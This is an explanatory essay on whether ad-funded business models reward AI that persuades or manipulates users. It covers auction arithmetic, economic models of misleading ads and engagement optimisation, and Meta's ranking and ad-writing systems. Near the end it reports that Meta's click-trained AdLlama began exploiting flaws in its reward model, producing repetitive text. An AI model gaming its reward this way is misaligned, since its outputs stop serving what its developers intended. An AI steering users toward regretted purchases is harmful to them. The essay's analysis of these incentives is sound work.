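# How targeted-advertising business models shape incentives to develop AI persuasion

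## How targeted advertising makes money

Targeted advertising means showing different ads to different people based on data about them or what they are doing. For example, a search engine may put a hotel ad beside a search for flights, and a social network may show ads for running shoes to people who follow marathon accounts. The biggest sellers are Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and Amazon. They run services that cost little or nothing to use, collect data as people use them, and charge other businesses to advertise to those people. Machine-learning systems, which learn from past data to predict what a person will do next, now make many of the decisions about who sees which ad.

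The research firm WARC expects advertisers worldwide to spend $1.34 trillion in 2026, up 11.9% on the year, according to Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). Social media accounts for $394.6 billion of that and search for $295.7 billion, and Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together take 59.7% of all spending outside China. WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026), which excludes US political ads, forecasts a similar total of $1.3 trillion but slower growth of 8.9%. Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026) reported in June that, on WPP Media's data, advertising now has its largest share of the world economy on record. These totals overstate spending on targeted advertising because they include billboards and ordinary television. WPP Media classes 83.7% of 2026 ad revenue as digital, but this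 share probably overstates targeted advertising too, because it includes the digital arms of television, radio and print.

Does this revenue reward companies for building AI that persuades or manipulates people, and if so, how strongly? The general worry is older than the AI. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, wrote in an early paper that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". The communication researcher Felix Simon, in *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*, quotes that line and makes a similar prediction about AI companies, now that OpenAI has begun to put ads in ChatGPT. The argument that advertising pays for manipulative AI has four claims in it:

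1. Ad revenue rewards influence over people as well as good matching of ads to people.
2. AI can infer people's traits, and sort people into groups, well enough to be useful for influence.
3. Systems that companies train on clicks, time or sales learn manipulative behaviour.
4. The result harms users or polarises the public.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A company might have a strong motive to influence people but no good means of doing it, or a system might learn manipulative tricks whose effects are too small to hurt anybody. Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the others. The claim about revenue depends on how advertising payments work.

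### Who pays whom

Targeted advertising involves users, advertisers and a platform, which is the company that runs both the service and the sale of ads. Users give the platform their attention and data in exchange for the service, and advertisers supply the money. According to Simon, free services keep turning to advertising because most people will not pay for a subscription, and a company that already has an audience can show it ads at almost no extra cost.

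The result an advertiser gets for its money varies. Meta's advertiser documentation, *Bidding overview*, distinguishes the result an advertiser wants (the "optimization goal") from the event that triggers a charge (the "billing event"). The billing event can be an impression (one showing of an ad), a click, or some other action. Meta gives two sample set-ups for a company promoting an app. In one, the company spends about $10 for every 1,000 people who see the ad in a day. In the other, it spends $10 for each person who installs the app. Meta bills by the impression in both, but in the second the system shows the ad to people who are more likely to install the app.

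A platform that charges for views still has good reason to care about sales, because an advertiser that pays for a thousand views and gets no customers will lower its bid or spend its budget elsewhere.

### Revenue as four numbers multiplied together

A platform's ad revenue is the product of four terms:

**revenue = users × time per user × ads per unit of time × price per ad**

Multiplying the first three gives the number of impressions. Meta publishes enough data to check the arithmetic. For the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion, including $63.06 billion from ads, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Impressions rose 10% from a year earlier and the average price per ad rose 14%. Multiplying 1.10 by 1.14 gives about 1.25, which matches the reported 26% growth in ad revenue apart from rounding. Meta had 3.64 billion daily users (Hutchinson,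 *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb*, 2026), so ad revenue averaged roughly $17 per daily user over the quarter, or 19 cents a day.

The quarter before is more informative about where growth comes from. Meta (2026) put its daily users up 3%, impressions up 14% and price per ad up 12%. If only the number of users had changed, ad revenue would have grown by 3%; it grew by 27%. Each user saw around 11% more ads than a year earlier, and each ad cost more. (Meta does not divide that 11% between longer use and more ads per hour.)

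AI can affect all four terms, but some more than others. It can do little to increase the number of users at a company that already reaches close to half of humanity every day. It can do more to increase time per user, because the systems that choose which posts and videos a person sees next can raise engagement, which is measured use of a service (time spent, clicks, replies and return visits). Training or tuning a system to raise those measures is called engagement optimisation. Ads per unit of time depends on ad load, the share of a user's time or screen that the platform gives to ads. Managers mostly decide the ad load, but a model can estimate how many ads a particular person will tolerate before leaving. That limit matters because the terms affect each other, and users may spend less time on a platform that doubles its ad load.

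Persuasion affects revenue most directly through the price per ad, since advertisers pay more for an impression that is more likely to end in a sale. Better AI may not explain all of Meta's 14% increase, because prices also rise when more advertisers compete for the same people. WARC expects technology and electronics companies alone to spend 20.7% more on ads this year. Meta credited AI with helping both engagement and ad sales but did not say how much of the growth it caused. According to Meta figures reported by EconoTimes, compared with similar businesses, advertisers who used the recommendations of Meta's AI business assistant got nearly 5% more conversions (sales or other desired actions) at the same cost per conversion and spent 9% more. This is consistent with better results leading to bigger budgets, but businesses that adopt a new tool may well have been growing faster already.

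Revenue is also not profit, and harm to users can later cost a company money. In the same quarter, Meta booked a $9.89 billion charge for an agreement with 52 attorneys general over teen mental health and social media. The charge was close to 16% of the quarter's ad revenue. But it came years after the engagement in dispute, and systems do not account for such charges when they pick the next ad.

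### An ad auction, step by step

The platform makes that calculation in an automatic auction each time it has an ad slot to fill. When someone opens an app, the platform gathers the ads aimed at people like them. For each ad, a model estimates the chance that this person will click, buy or sign up after seeing it, which is called the predicted action rate. The platform multiplies that rate by the advertiser's bid, adjusts for the ad's quality, and shows the ad with the highest total. An older Facebook bidding guide gives the total as the bid times the estimated action rate, plus a "user value". The highest bidder can therefore lose, as The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* explains.

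Suppose two advertisers want the same slot, setting quality aside for now. Advertiser A offers $20 per sale, and the model predicts a 0.5% chance that its ad will produce one. Advertiser B offers $8, but its ad has a 1% chance. B then uses an AI system to rewrite its ad text.

| Ad | Bid per sale | Predicted action rate | Value of one showing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $20 | 0.5% | 10 cents |
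| B, original text | $8 | 1.0% | 8 cents |
| B, AI-written text | $8 | 1.5% | 12 cents |

With the original text A wins. With the new text B wins, without raising its bid by a cent.

The platform also gains, and in this case by the same amount under two common pricing rules. If the winner pays the full value of its bid, the platform's income per showing rises from 10 cents to 12. If the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, income rises from 8 cents to 10. Either way, the better text earns the platform an extra $20 per thousand showings. Under the second rule, the platform can profit even from an improvement that fails to win. If the new text had raised B only to 1.2%, B would still have lost, at 9.6 cents, but A would have paid 9.6 cents instead of 8.

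The extra half a percentage point could come from a better match or from stronger influence. If B sells boots, the new text might mention that they come in wide sizes, and people with wide feet realise that these are the boots they have been looking for. Or the text might influence people in a bad way, by falsely claiming that only two pairs are left so that they buy in a hurry. In both cases, the number that enters the auction is 1.5% and the platform earns the same 2 cents. This part of the payment therefore gives the platform no reason to prefer the text about wide sizes. The case against the business model starts from this fact, though it does not show that any platform wants false scarcity claims.

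Two features of real auctions tend to weaken the incentive to manipulate. The first is that the predicted action rate counts every sale that follows an ad, including sales that would have happened anyway. Advertisers care, or should care, about the incremental effect, meaning the actions that the ad caused. If ten of B's fifteen buyers per thousand were going to buy the boots regardless, the ad caused five sales, but the auction values it as if it had caused all fifteen. A platform can therefore raise its revenue by getting better at finding people who are about to buy, without influencing them. As long as advertisers don't check which sales their ads caused, platforms can substitute good prediction for persuasion, possibly at lower cost.

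The other is the quality adjustment. Facebook said it accounted for ad quality, the experience people have after they click, positive and negative reactions to the ad, and how often the person has already seen it. If complaints about the false scarcity claim took 3 cents off B's total, B would drop to 9 cents and A would win again. The adjustment penalizes ads that annoy or disappoint people, but it probably does much less to discourage influence that people never notice, because they have nothing to complain about.

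### Lists, goals and reports of sales

Before the auction, the advertiser chooses whom it wants to reach. Jon Loomer, who writes guides for Facebook advertisers, lists the usual controls as age, gender, location, interests, behaviours and custom audiences. A custom audience is a list of people that the advertiser uploads, identified for example by email address. A shop might upload last year's customers. People on the list won't necessarily see the ad, since it still has to win its auctions.

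Platforms have encouraged advertisers to rely less on such controls. In *Understanding Liquidity* (2019), Facebook told marketers that their money would go to the most valuable impressions once people "take their hands off the controls" and let machine learning choose. The result is outcome-optimised bidding, in which the advertiser names a goal and the platform's AI decides whom to show the ad to and how much to bid. Meta offers goals including link clicks, video views, conversations, app installs, sales on the advertiser's own website, and the value of those sales. The choice of goal matters because a system set to optimise for clicks finds people who click, and they may be quite different from the people who buy.

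A platform can't see a sale on a shop's own website unless the shop reports it, so advertisers send the data back, usually through a piece of code on the site or in the app. The platform links each report to the person and the ad, which gives its model another example to learn from. The example records that the person bought something, but not why. More examples improve the model's predictions, which makes later impressions more valuable. In its results, Meta warns investors that it depends on "data signals" and on mobile operating systems that it does not control.

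### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Advertising took all of these forms long before AI. The legal scholar Zardiashvili (2024) gives examples in *Power and dignity*, a thesis on online advertising in the European Union. A travel agency that announces it can help people plan a holiday is informing them, because those who already wanted that help now know where to get it. If the agency suggests that summer would be a good time to go away, it is persuading them, because it is trying to create a wish they may not have had. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or chooses by communicating with them, and it is not wrong in itself.

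Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness instead of giving them reasons. For example, after a public outcry over the harmful effects of ephedra, a stimulant in some diet pills, certain manufacturers put "ephedra-free" labels on pills that had never contained it. The labels were true, but they worked by making the pills look less risky than their rivals. Zardiashvili's definition is narrower and counts a commercial practice as manipulation only if it is both hidden and aimed at a weakness in how people decide. The wider definition also covers pressure that people can see, such as a countdown clock beside a price.

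The line between persuasion and manipulation is blurry in practice, and regulators have long tolerated exaggeration, such as Coca-Cola's claim to be "the real thing", on the theory that consumers learn to discount it. Zardiashvili doubts that this defence works as well online, where people attend to the content and forget about the medium, which a company can rearrange around them. In the thesis, Zardiashvili argues that manipulation can occur when companies draw out people's attention, time and data, and when they personalise ads to exploit people's vulnerabilities. These correspond fairly closely to two drivers of revenue, time per user and price per ad.

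Some firms skip the auction and sell targeted influence directly to election campaigns and governments. These clients pay to change people's minds or to gain votes that would otherwise not have been cast, so they have less use for reaching people who would have done what they wanted anyway.

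## Economic theory: when ad revenue rewards manipulation

Ad auctions can reward misleading ads as well as ads that suit the people who see them. Economists have modeled when misleading people is more profitable, and the results depend heavily on how well people understand the ads they see and what they do when an ad disappoints them.

### Do ads inform people or create their wants?

This argument long predates targeted advertising. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, held that advertising's central function is to create desires. If so, the wants that goods satisfy cannot justify making more of them, because producers created those wants too. Galbraith added that ads work only on people who are already comfortable, since hungry people already know they need food.

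In his reply, *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), Friedrich Hayek agreed that people would not want most of the comforts of civilisation if others did not produce them, but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. People are not born wanting to read novels, for example, but that desire can still be important.

Nelson's *Advertising as Information* (1974) is the best-known defence of ads as a source of information. Buyers can check some qualities before they pay, such as the style of a dress, so sellers gain little by lying about them. They discover others, such as the taste of canned tuna, only after buying, and their main recourse then is not to buy the brand again. Nelson thought this was enough to make some claims believable. People can trust an ad that calls Pepto-Bismol a stomach remedy, because its maker has no use for customers with athlete's foot. But they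 learn nothing from a claim that it is the most soothing remedy, because the maker of the least soothing one would say the same. Nelson expected consumers to realise this and ignore such claims, so they would be least inclined to believe the lies that sellers had most reason to tell.

Even so, the US Federal Trade Commission found 58 ads deceptive about a product's quality in the first half of 1965, all of them about qualities that buyers could not check in advance. Nelson also admitted that he had no way to analyse whether ads change people's tastes, and Galbraith's main point was that they do.

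### Behaviour modification or good aim?

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff directed a stronger version of Galbraith's charge at technology companies. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) summarises her claim: companies with vast amounts of data can modify what people do, and their profits depend on doing so. Acemoglu and colleagues object that this claim alone doesn't show harm, because a platform can also modify behaviour by steering people towards better products.

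Other critics doubt that targeted ads have this power to persuade. In *Zuck's Empire of Oily Rags*, the writer Doctorow (2018) argued that the ads rarely persuaded anyone, and that when they worked it was usually because the advertiser had figured out what people already wanted. For example, people who had shopped for a sofa saw ads for sofas, sometimes after they had bought one. Doctorow later wrote a book-length reply to Zuboff, arguing that the danger came from monopoly power instead, according to Boing Boing (2020). In *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, the security expert Schneier (2020) blamed both surveillance and monopoly.

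Tim Hwang, a former Google policy executive, went further in the book *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020). Data & Society's *AdTech and the Attention Economy* summarises his argument that online ads mostly don't work, that their numbers are unreliable, and that the market is at risk of collapse. The market has not collapsed. Numlock's *Tim Hwang on the Subprime Attention Crisis* put digital advertising at $325 billion in 2019, and the digital part of WPP Media's 2026 forecast is about $1.1 trillion. This growth doesn't prove that the ads persuade anyone, since advertisers can overpay for a long time. If Hwang is right, platforms have less reason to build persuasive AI than to build AI that looks persuasive, for example by taking credit for sales that would have happened anyway.

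Doctorow also pointed out, in a passage quoted in Dataswyft's *In defence of mind control*, that tripling a product's sales rate is unimpressive if the rate starts far below 1%. This is a good argument against the claim that ads control minds, but a weaker one against the claim that platforms have an incentive to make ads more persuasive. Suppose a better ad raises the rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. Only two more people in a thousand buy, but an advertiser that bids a fixed amount per sale now offers three times as much for each showing. A platform can therefore have a strong reason to pursue effects that are tiny for the average person.

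### A model with naive and sophisticated users

Nelson's argument relied on consumers discounting what advertisers tell them. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when some consumers don't. In the model, a platform offers entertainment and can show ads for one firm's product. The product suits only some users, and nobody knows in advance whether it will suit them. An ad gives each viewer a useful but imperfect hint. Sometimes it produces a false positive, making the product look right for someone it does not suit. Sophisticated users know how often this happens, but naive users underestimate it, perhaps because they don't realise how closely the platform has tailored the ad to them.

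For example, an online course might cost nothing to supply and be worth $100 to the 30% of users it suits and nothing to the rest. Suppose its ad looks convincing to everyone the course suits and to 40% of the others, or 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 58% of viewers. A sophisticated user who finds the ad convincing puts the chance that the course suits them at 0.30/0.58, or about 52%. A naive user, who thinks the ad looks convincing only to people the course suits, puts it at 100%. The table shows the most that each would pay.

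| User | Before the ad | Ad looks convincing (58%) | Ad does not (42%) | Average after the ad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated | $30 | $52 | $0 | $30 |
| Naive | $30 | $100 | $0 | $58 |

If all users are sophisticated, the firm gains nothing by advertising. It takes in $30 per user whether it sells to everyone at $30 or shows the ad and sells to 58% of them at about $52. If all users are naive, it can show the ad, charge $100 and take in $58 per user. The extra $28 comes from the 28% of users who pay $100 for a course that is useless to them.

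The platform can capture this extra profit by charging for ads, or it can charge users a subscription instead. Ads take time away from the entertainment, so each user will accept only so many. Naive users accept more because they overestimate how much the ads teach them. A platform funded only by ads raises its ad load until naive users are only just willing to stay, by which point the sophisticated ones have left. If it can offer two plans, sophisticated users pay for a version without ads and naive users pick the free one with heavy ads. The platform doesn't need to know who is naive, because users separate themselves by choosing a plan.

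Sophisticated users also lose, because the firm charges everyone the same price. Suppose 60% of users are naive and only they see the ad for the course. At $100 the firm earns 0.60 × $58 = $34.80 per user, more than the $30 it earns without the ad, so it advertises and raises its price. Sophisticated users stop buying. They lose nothing in this simple example, because the course was worth no more to them on average than the original $30 price. In the full model, people buy more or less of the product as its price changes, so a higher price does leave them worse off. If only 40% of users are naive, advertising earns $23.20 per user and the firm doesn't do it, so a large enough group of sophisticated users protects the naive ones. When the firm does advertise, Acemoglu and colleagues find that both groups end up worse off than if the platform did not exist. They cite a nine-year Facebook experiment,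 in which the nuisance of ads looked small, as a hint that the larger harms come through effects like this one.

Acemoglu and colleagues then let the platform choose how much naive users underestimate false positives, for instance through ad design and placement. The platform always chooses the most misleading setting available, because more misleading ads let the firm charge more and make naive users willing to view more ads.

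This strongly supports the claim that ad revenue rewards manipulation, but the model probably overstates how much of that revenue comes from manipulation. Ads shown to sophisticated users earn nothing only because the model uses straight-line demand curves, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge. The model also assumes that everyone already knows the product exists and what it costs. In reality, an honest ad can bring in a well-informed buyer who had never heard of the course, and the platform gets paid for that too. Finally, if naive users read too little into ads instead of too much, no firm would pay to mislead them in this way.

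### Why competition doesn't cure it, and what a tax does

Suppose a second firm offers an equally good course. Without ads, the two firms undercut each other until the price reaches cost, which is zero here. With ads, a naive user who has seen a convincing ad for the first course and none for the second values the first at $100 and the second at $30. The first firm can then charge up to $70 even if its rival gives its course away, which is more than the $30 a single firm could charge without ads. In the model, too, ads can push prices under competition above what a monopolist would charge without them.

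Competition between platforms helps a little more. Two platforms that offer the same entertainment drive each other's subscription fees to zero, so they can make money only from ads. Since users can switch, neither platform can show quite as many ads as a monopolist would. But naive users overvalue the ads, so a platform would not win them over by cutting ads sharply. Each platform also still chooses the most misleading setting. These results assume that each person uses one platform and that content quality is fixed. If platforms also competed by making better content, users might gain overall.

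A tax on ad revenue makes subscriptions relatively more profitable. In the example with 60% naive users, ads raise the firm's income by $4.80 per user, or $8 per naive user, and the platform can claim all of it. Suppose the platform could instead charge each naive user $5 for a subscription. With a 25% tax, it would still keep $6 per naive user from ads, so it would stick with ads and users would be no better off. With a 40% tax, it would keep only $4.80 per naive user and would switch to subscriptions. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a high enough flat tax always improves welfare when the platform would otherwise offer an ad-funded plan, but they do not estimate how high the rate would have to be in practice.

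The ideal policy in the model still includes some ads, because ads help people choose. A planner would like to show fewer ads to naive users than to sophisticated ones, but this is impossible if users choose their own plans, because naive users would pick the plan with more ads. The best workable policy is a single moderate ad load for everybody. A government could achieve this by taxing only the ads above that level and using subsidies to lower the price of the product and keep the platform free.

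### Products that look better than they are

In the online-course model, AI at most helps to tailor ads. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2023 paper, examines what changes when a platform can use AI to predict which products will fool a particular user. The platform offers the user one of several products at a time and sets its price. Only bad products eventually disappoint the user, but some have what the model calls "glossiness", which hides their flaws for a while. This might be an attractive look, or a cost that arrives late, as with some credit cards and subscription programmes. Neither the platform nor the user knows which products are glossy until AI lets the platform work it out from the behaviour of similar customers, and the user doesn't realise that the platform then knows.

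The effect on users depends on how long the gloss lasts. Suppose half of all products are good, half of the bad ones are glossy, and a bad product without gloss disappoints its buyer after two months on average. Only bad products can be glossy, so a product without gloss has a two-in-three chance of being good. Over two years, the platform can expect to keep selling it for about 17 months. If gloss wears off after a week, a glossy product sells for little more than two months, so the platform uses what it knows to avoid glossy products, and the user gains. If gloss lasts ten years on average, a glossy product sells for about 22 of the 24 months, so the platform does better by pushing it, even though it knows the product is bad.

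A wider choice of products makes this worse. With the same numbers, each product has a one-in-four chance of being glossy. A platform with four products has at least one glossy product to push 68% of the time, and a platform with twenty almost always has one.

The harm depends on the user not realizing what the platform knows. A user who did would treat a suspiciously strong recommendation as a warning. The model assumes that the platform's data reveal gloss but nothing else about quality, whereas a real shop learns from returns and complaints. It also assumes that a user who discovers a bad product gives up on that product without becoming suspicious of the platform. The model fits an online shop better than a social network, since the platform sets the prices and profits directly from the sales.

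### When persuasion lowers prices

Persuasive ads don't always hurt buyers as a group. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) studies ads that carry no information and simply raise what chosen people are willing to pay, at a cost that grows with the size of the increase. In its main example, what people would pay is spread evenly, say from $0 to $100. With no ads, a monopolist charges $50. If ads must raise everyone's valuation by the same amount, the most profitable campaign raises the price to about $57. If the seller can target ads precisely, the price rises to about $82, because the seller can raise the valuations of people just short of $82 to exactly that amount and so lose fewer customers at the higher price.

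The same technology can also benefit buyers overall. Someone who cared only about buyers would target the ads at people who value the product at slightly less than $27 and raise their valuations to $27. So many more people would then buy at $27 that the monopolist would choose that low price. Everyone who already valued the product at more than $27 would pay much less than before. The people persuaded by the ads would lose out, but by less in total than the others would gain.

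No seller would pay for the second campaign. A platform that takes a commission on sales and wants shoppers to come back might conceivably run something like it, and Dai and Koh discuss platforms that balance the two sides. But in an ad auction the money comes from advertisers, so the $82 campaign is more likely. Dai and Koh also find that a seller who controls both the information and the persuasion would choose "no information and all hype".

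These results judge buyers by what they wanted before they saw the ads. If an ad makes people really value the product more, buyers whom it wins over may be better off, and the best campaign for consumers would raise valuations more widely while keeping the price low, at about $25. Galbraith and Hayek disagreed about whether such changes in valuation should count, and mathematics can't settle the question, though it matters for policy. According to Dai and Koh, a plain ban or tax can reduce the harm but can't leave consumers better off than they would be with no ads. Rules that limit how finely firms target people and how strongly they influence them could do so, at least in principle.

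### Engagement is a poor measure of what users want

Ad revenue also depends on how much time people spend on a service, and a platform that tries to increase that time can act against its users' interests without meaning to exploit them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) assumes a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but can't observe it, so it maximises engagement instead. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guests were hoping someone would take the bowl away.

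Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each post or video, the impulsive side may carry on to the next one, with a probability that Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". Otherwise, the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. The thoughtful side also decides whether to visit at all, correctly foreseeing how long the impulsive side will keep the user there.

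For example, suppose a user wants ten items per visit on average. Each of these is worth 2 units and takes time that would be worth 1 unit elsewhere, for a net gain of 1. Every item after that is worth nothing but takes the same time, for a net loss of 1. If *p* is the moreishness, the user's impulsive side adds *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items on average.

| Moreishness | Items per visit | Net value of the visit |
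| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 91% (10/11) | 20 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

The platform sees only the middle column, where the figures improve until the user suddenly leaves. Engagement peaks when the visit has become worthless. Better content would also have lengthened visits, so the platform can't tell from visit length whether its content has become better or only more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues allow that engagement can sometimes be a good guide. Moreish content can also be better content, and engagement and welfare then rise together up to a point before they diverge.

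An ad-funded platform has less reason to correct this mistake. If it shows one ad for every five items, it earns revenue from two ads at the top of the table and from four just before the user quits.

### Leaving, reputation and learning

Users' ability to leave limits the harm only loosely. In the engagement example, they leave only once the visit is worth nothing to them, so the platform can first destroy almost all of the visit's value. Naive users in the model of Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues have even less protection. They stay because they mistakenly think they are gaining, so they can end up worse off than if they had never joined. Being able to leave protects people much less against ads they wrongly find helpful than against harm they notice, such as boredom or too many ads.

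That model also leaves out reputation, since the firm sells its product only once. Repeat purchases would offer only limited protection against misleading ads. Suppose the online course has a sequel, and only satisfied customers buy it. Out of 100 naive users, the misleading ad brings in 58 buyers, of whom 30 are satisfied. An honest ad brings in the same 30. Both sellers then have 30 customers for the sequel, but the misleading one has made 28 extra sales. Nelson's own argument allows for this, since repeat custom keeps a claim honest only if buyers' belief in it doesn't raise the profit on first sales or if the seller can make it true at no cost. Reputation deters misleading ads when disappointed buyers reduce the seller's profits, by demanding refunds or warning their friends. A firm that expects to stay in business for years has more to lose this way than one selling a novelty product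 for a season.

Learning is probably the most serious challenge to the model. Nelson thought that people who lost money by trusting ads would soon stop trusting them. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues add learning in an extension, where naive users become sophisticated after a convincing ad sells them something useless. Heavy advertising then reduces the number of users it can mislead. Suppose 20% of new users are sophisticated. If a naive user is as likely to learn in a given month as to leave the platform, the sophisticated share settles at 60%. If users leave ten times as fast as they learn, it settles at 27%.

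The model's main results hold when turnover is high. To justify that assumption, Acemoglu and colleagues cite figures for typical apps, which keep only 5–8% of new users after a month. These figures seem to be a poor guide to the largest ad platforms, where many users have been active for years. People who delete an app also remember what they have learned about ads. On the other hand, assuming that one bad purchase teaches people everything overstates how much they learn, particularly if AI keeps changing what the ads look like.

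### Do subscriptions remove the incentive?

In the model with naive users, a platform funded only by subscriptions has no reason to mislead anyone about products, because it sells no ads. Many real companies, however, combine subscriptions with advertising. Acemoglu and colleagues cite 2025 data showing that, among streaming services offering plans with and without ads, 46% of subscriptions were to the plan with ads. Adding an ad-free paid plan can make naive users worse off, because the risk of losing sophisticated users discourages a platform with only one plan from advertising heavily. If it can sell those users an ad-free plan, it advertises heavily in some cases where it would otherwise have relied on subscriptions alone.

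Subscriptions do change the incentive to keep people scrolling. In the engagement example, a platform that charged people what a visit was worth to them would do best in the first row of the table, where the value is 10, and would gain nothing from the extra ten items. But it would still observe only how long people stayed. If it treated long visits as a sign that customers were happy and would renew, it would move down the table just as an ad-funded platform does, at least until people began to cancel. To avoid this, it would need other evidence of what users value, such as surveys. Subscriptions can also be glossy products, with a free trial followed by charges that people notice only months later.

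## Company records: the AI that advertising platforms build

Economic theory can show when manipulation would be profitable, but finding out what platforms build takes evidence such as company records. Many of the most detailed records come from Meta, which describes its ad systems in engineering posts and reports their gains to investors. Leaks and lawsuits have also made many of its internal documents public.

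Meta's total spending is a poor guide to its ad AI, and the engineering posts are more specific. The company's capital expenditure reached $34.91 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes, but Meta is also building general-purpose AI, including Muse Wonder, a model it launched that quarter.

### Choosing one ad out of millions

Meta has tens of millions of ads to choose from and a fraction of a second to choose one, so it can't run its best models on all of them. A system called Andromeda, which Meta described in December 2024, first cuts the candidates to a few thousand. It sorts ads into a branching index and searches only the promising branches. Before Andromeda, this stage relied on many hand-written rules and could personalise only a little.

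Larger models then rank the remaining ads. They learn partly from GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, which predicts what people will do and, despite its name, doesn't write ads. Hundreds of models that are smaller and faster than GEM learn from it. Meta trains GEM on how people respond to both ads and ordinary posts, along with details such as the person's age and location and the ad's format (Meta, 2025). Training adjusts GEM according to whether its predictions of clicks and sales were too high or too low.

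These records can include thousands of actions per person. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) explains how the company uses them without slowing down the app. A large model processes each person's history in advance and condenses it into a list of numbers. When an ad slot opens, a faster model combines those numbers with the person's latest activity and the available ads. Histories that mixed views, clicks and purchases gave better results than those with a single kind of action, so even records of what people only looked at help Meta sell ads.

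Each doubling of computing power also brought roughly the same improvement in prediction error, and Meta saw no sign of this levelling off. GEM's training compute grew fourfold in 12 months, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026). Each further doubling costs more than the last, but a 1% rise in Meta's ad revenue is now worth about $2.5 billion a year, so small improvements can justify a lot of computing.

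Andromeda and GEM help choose which existing ads to show people, so any manipulation has to come from that choice. If an ad with a false countdown clock sells well to impulsive people, the system can learn to show it to them without anyone at Meta labelling them as impulsive. Meta hopes to develop GEM into a single model that ranks ads and ordinary posts together.

### What the reported gains measure

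Meta credits improvements to its ranking system with 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*). Meta's Andromeda system now considers more of each business's products, and GEM uses more data on how people have responded to ads. A newer system, GenRecs, predicts interest even in new ads that few people have seen. MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI* describes Meta's "Generative Recommender", apparently the same system, as based on a large language model.

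Earlier gains were smaller. GEM raised conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's main feed in the second quarter of 2025. A larger GEM with a new way of learning from people's histories raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5% late that year, according to PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains*.

If the two 2026 figures share a baseline, conversions per click rose by about 7%. This is mild evidence that Meta's ranking is not simply getting better at baiting people into clicking, because people who click out of curiosity and then leave would lower that ratio. The increase could reflect better matching of ads to people, more persuasive ads, or better prediction of who was about to buy anyway.

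Engineering posts also tend to report successes, since a company has little reason to publish a failed model. Meta's posts give no figures for refunds, regretted purchases or complaints.

In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft tested two language models that judge how well an ad fits a search. When they changed only the advertiser's name in 2,000 real pairs of searches and retail ads, both models' judgements shifted, generally in favour of one well-known retailer. In some made-up searches about jobs, the judgements also followed stereotypes about gender and occupation. The study shows that a "relevance" score can reflect things other than how well an ad fits what someone wants, though it doesn't measure persuasion.

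### Training a language model on clicks

Meta has also trained AI to write the ads. Its Text Generation tool suggests variations on an advertiser's text. The advertiser can select up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing ones more often. The first model behind the tool, released in November 2023, imitated a curated set of rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained to write text that people would click on.

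The training had four steps:

1. **Collect pairs of ads.** Advertisers had already tested different human-written texts with the same image and the same audience settings. Jiang and colleagues built about 7 million pairs from these tests and marked the text with the higher click rate in each pair as the winner.
2. **Train a reward model.** This model reads a text and gives it a score. The gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that one text beats the other: P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). If A scores half a point more than B, for example, A's chance is 62%. Training adjusts the scores to make the real winners more likely.
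3. **Train the writer.** A small language model, Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters, had first learned to imitate good ads. It now wrote new variations, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring text more likely in future. The full objective was **reward − penalty for drifting from the original model − penalty for length**.
4. **Stop early enough.** With more training the scores kept rising, but the text became repetitive or irrelevant, probably because the writer was exploiting flaws in the reward model. The team chose an earlier version with the help of a second reward model and a small number of human ratings.

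The reward model was surprisingly weak. It picked the winner in only about 57% of pairs it had not seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. But even a weak signal can change what a language model writes if training applies it repeatedly.

Meta then tested AdLlama on real ads for ten weeks, from February to April 2024. It randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good ads. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The click rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or two extra clicks per thousand showings. The standard error in the paper implies a 95% confidence interval for this increase from just under 1% to about 13%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A simpler comparison of total clicks and showings put the increase at 13%.

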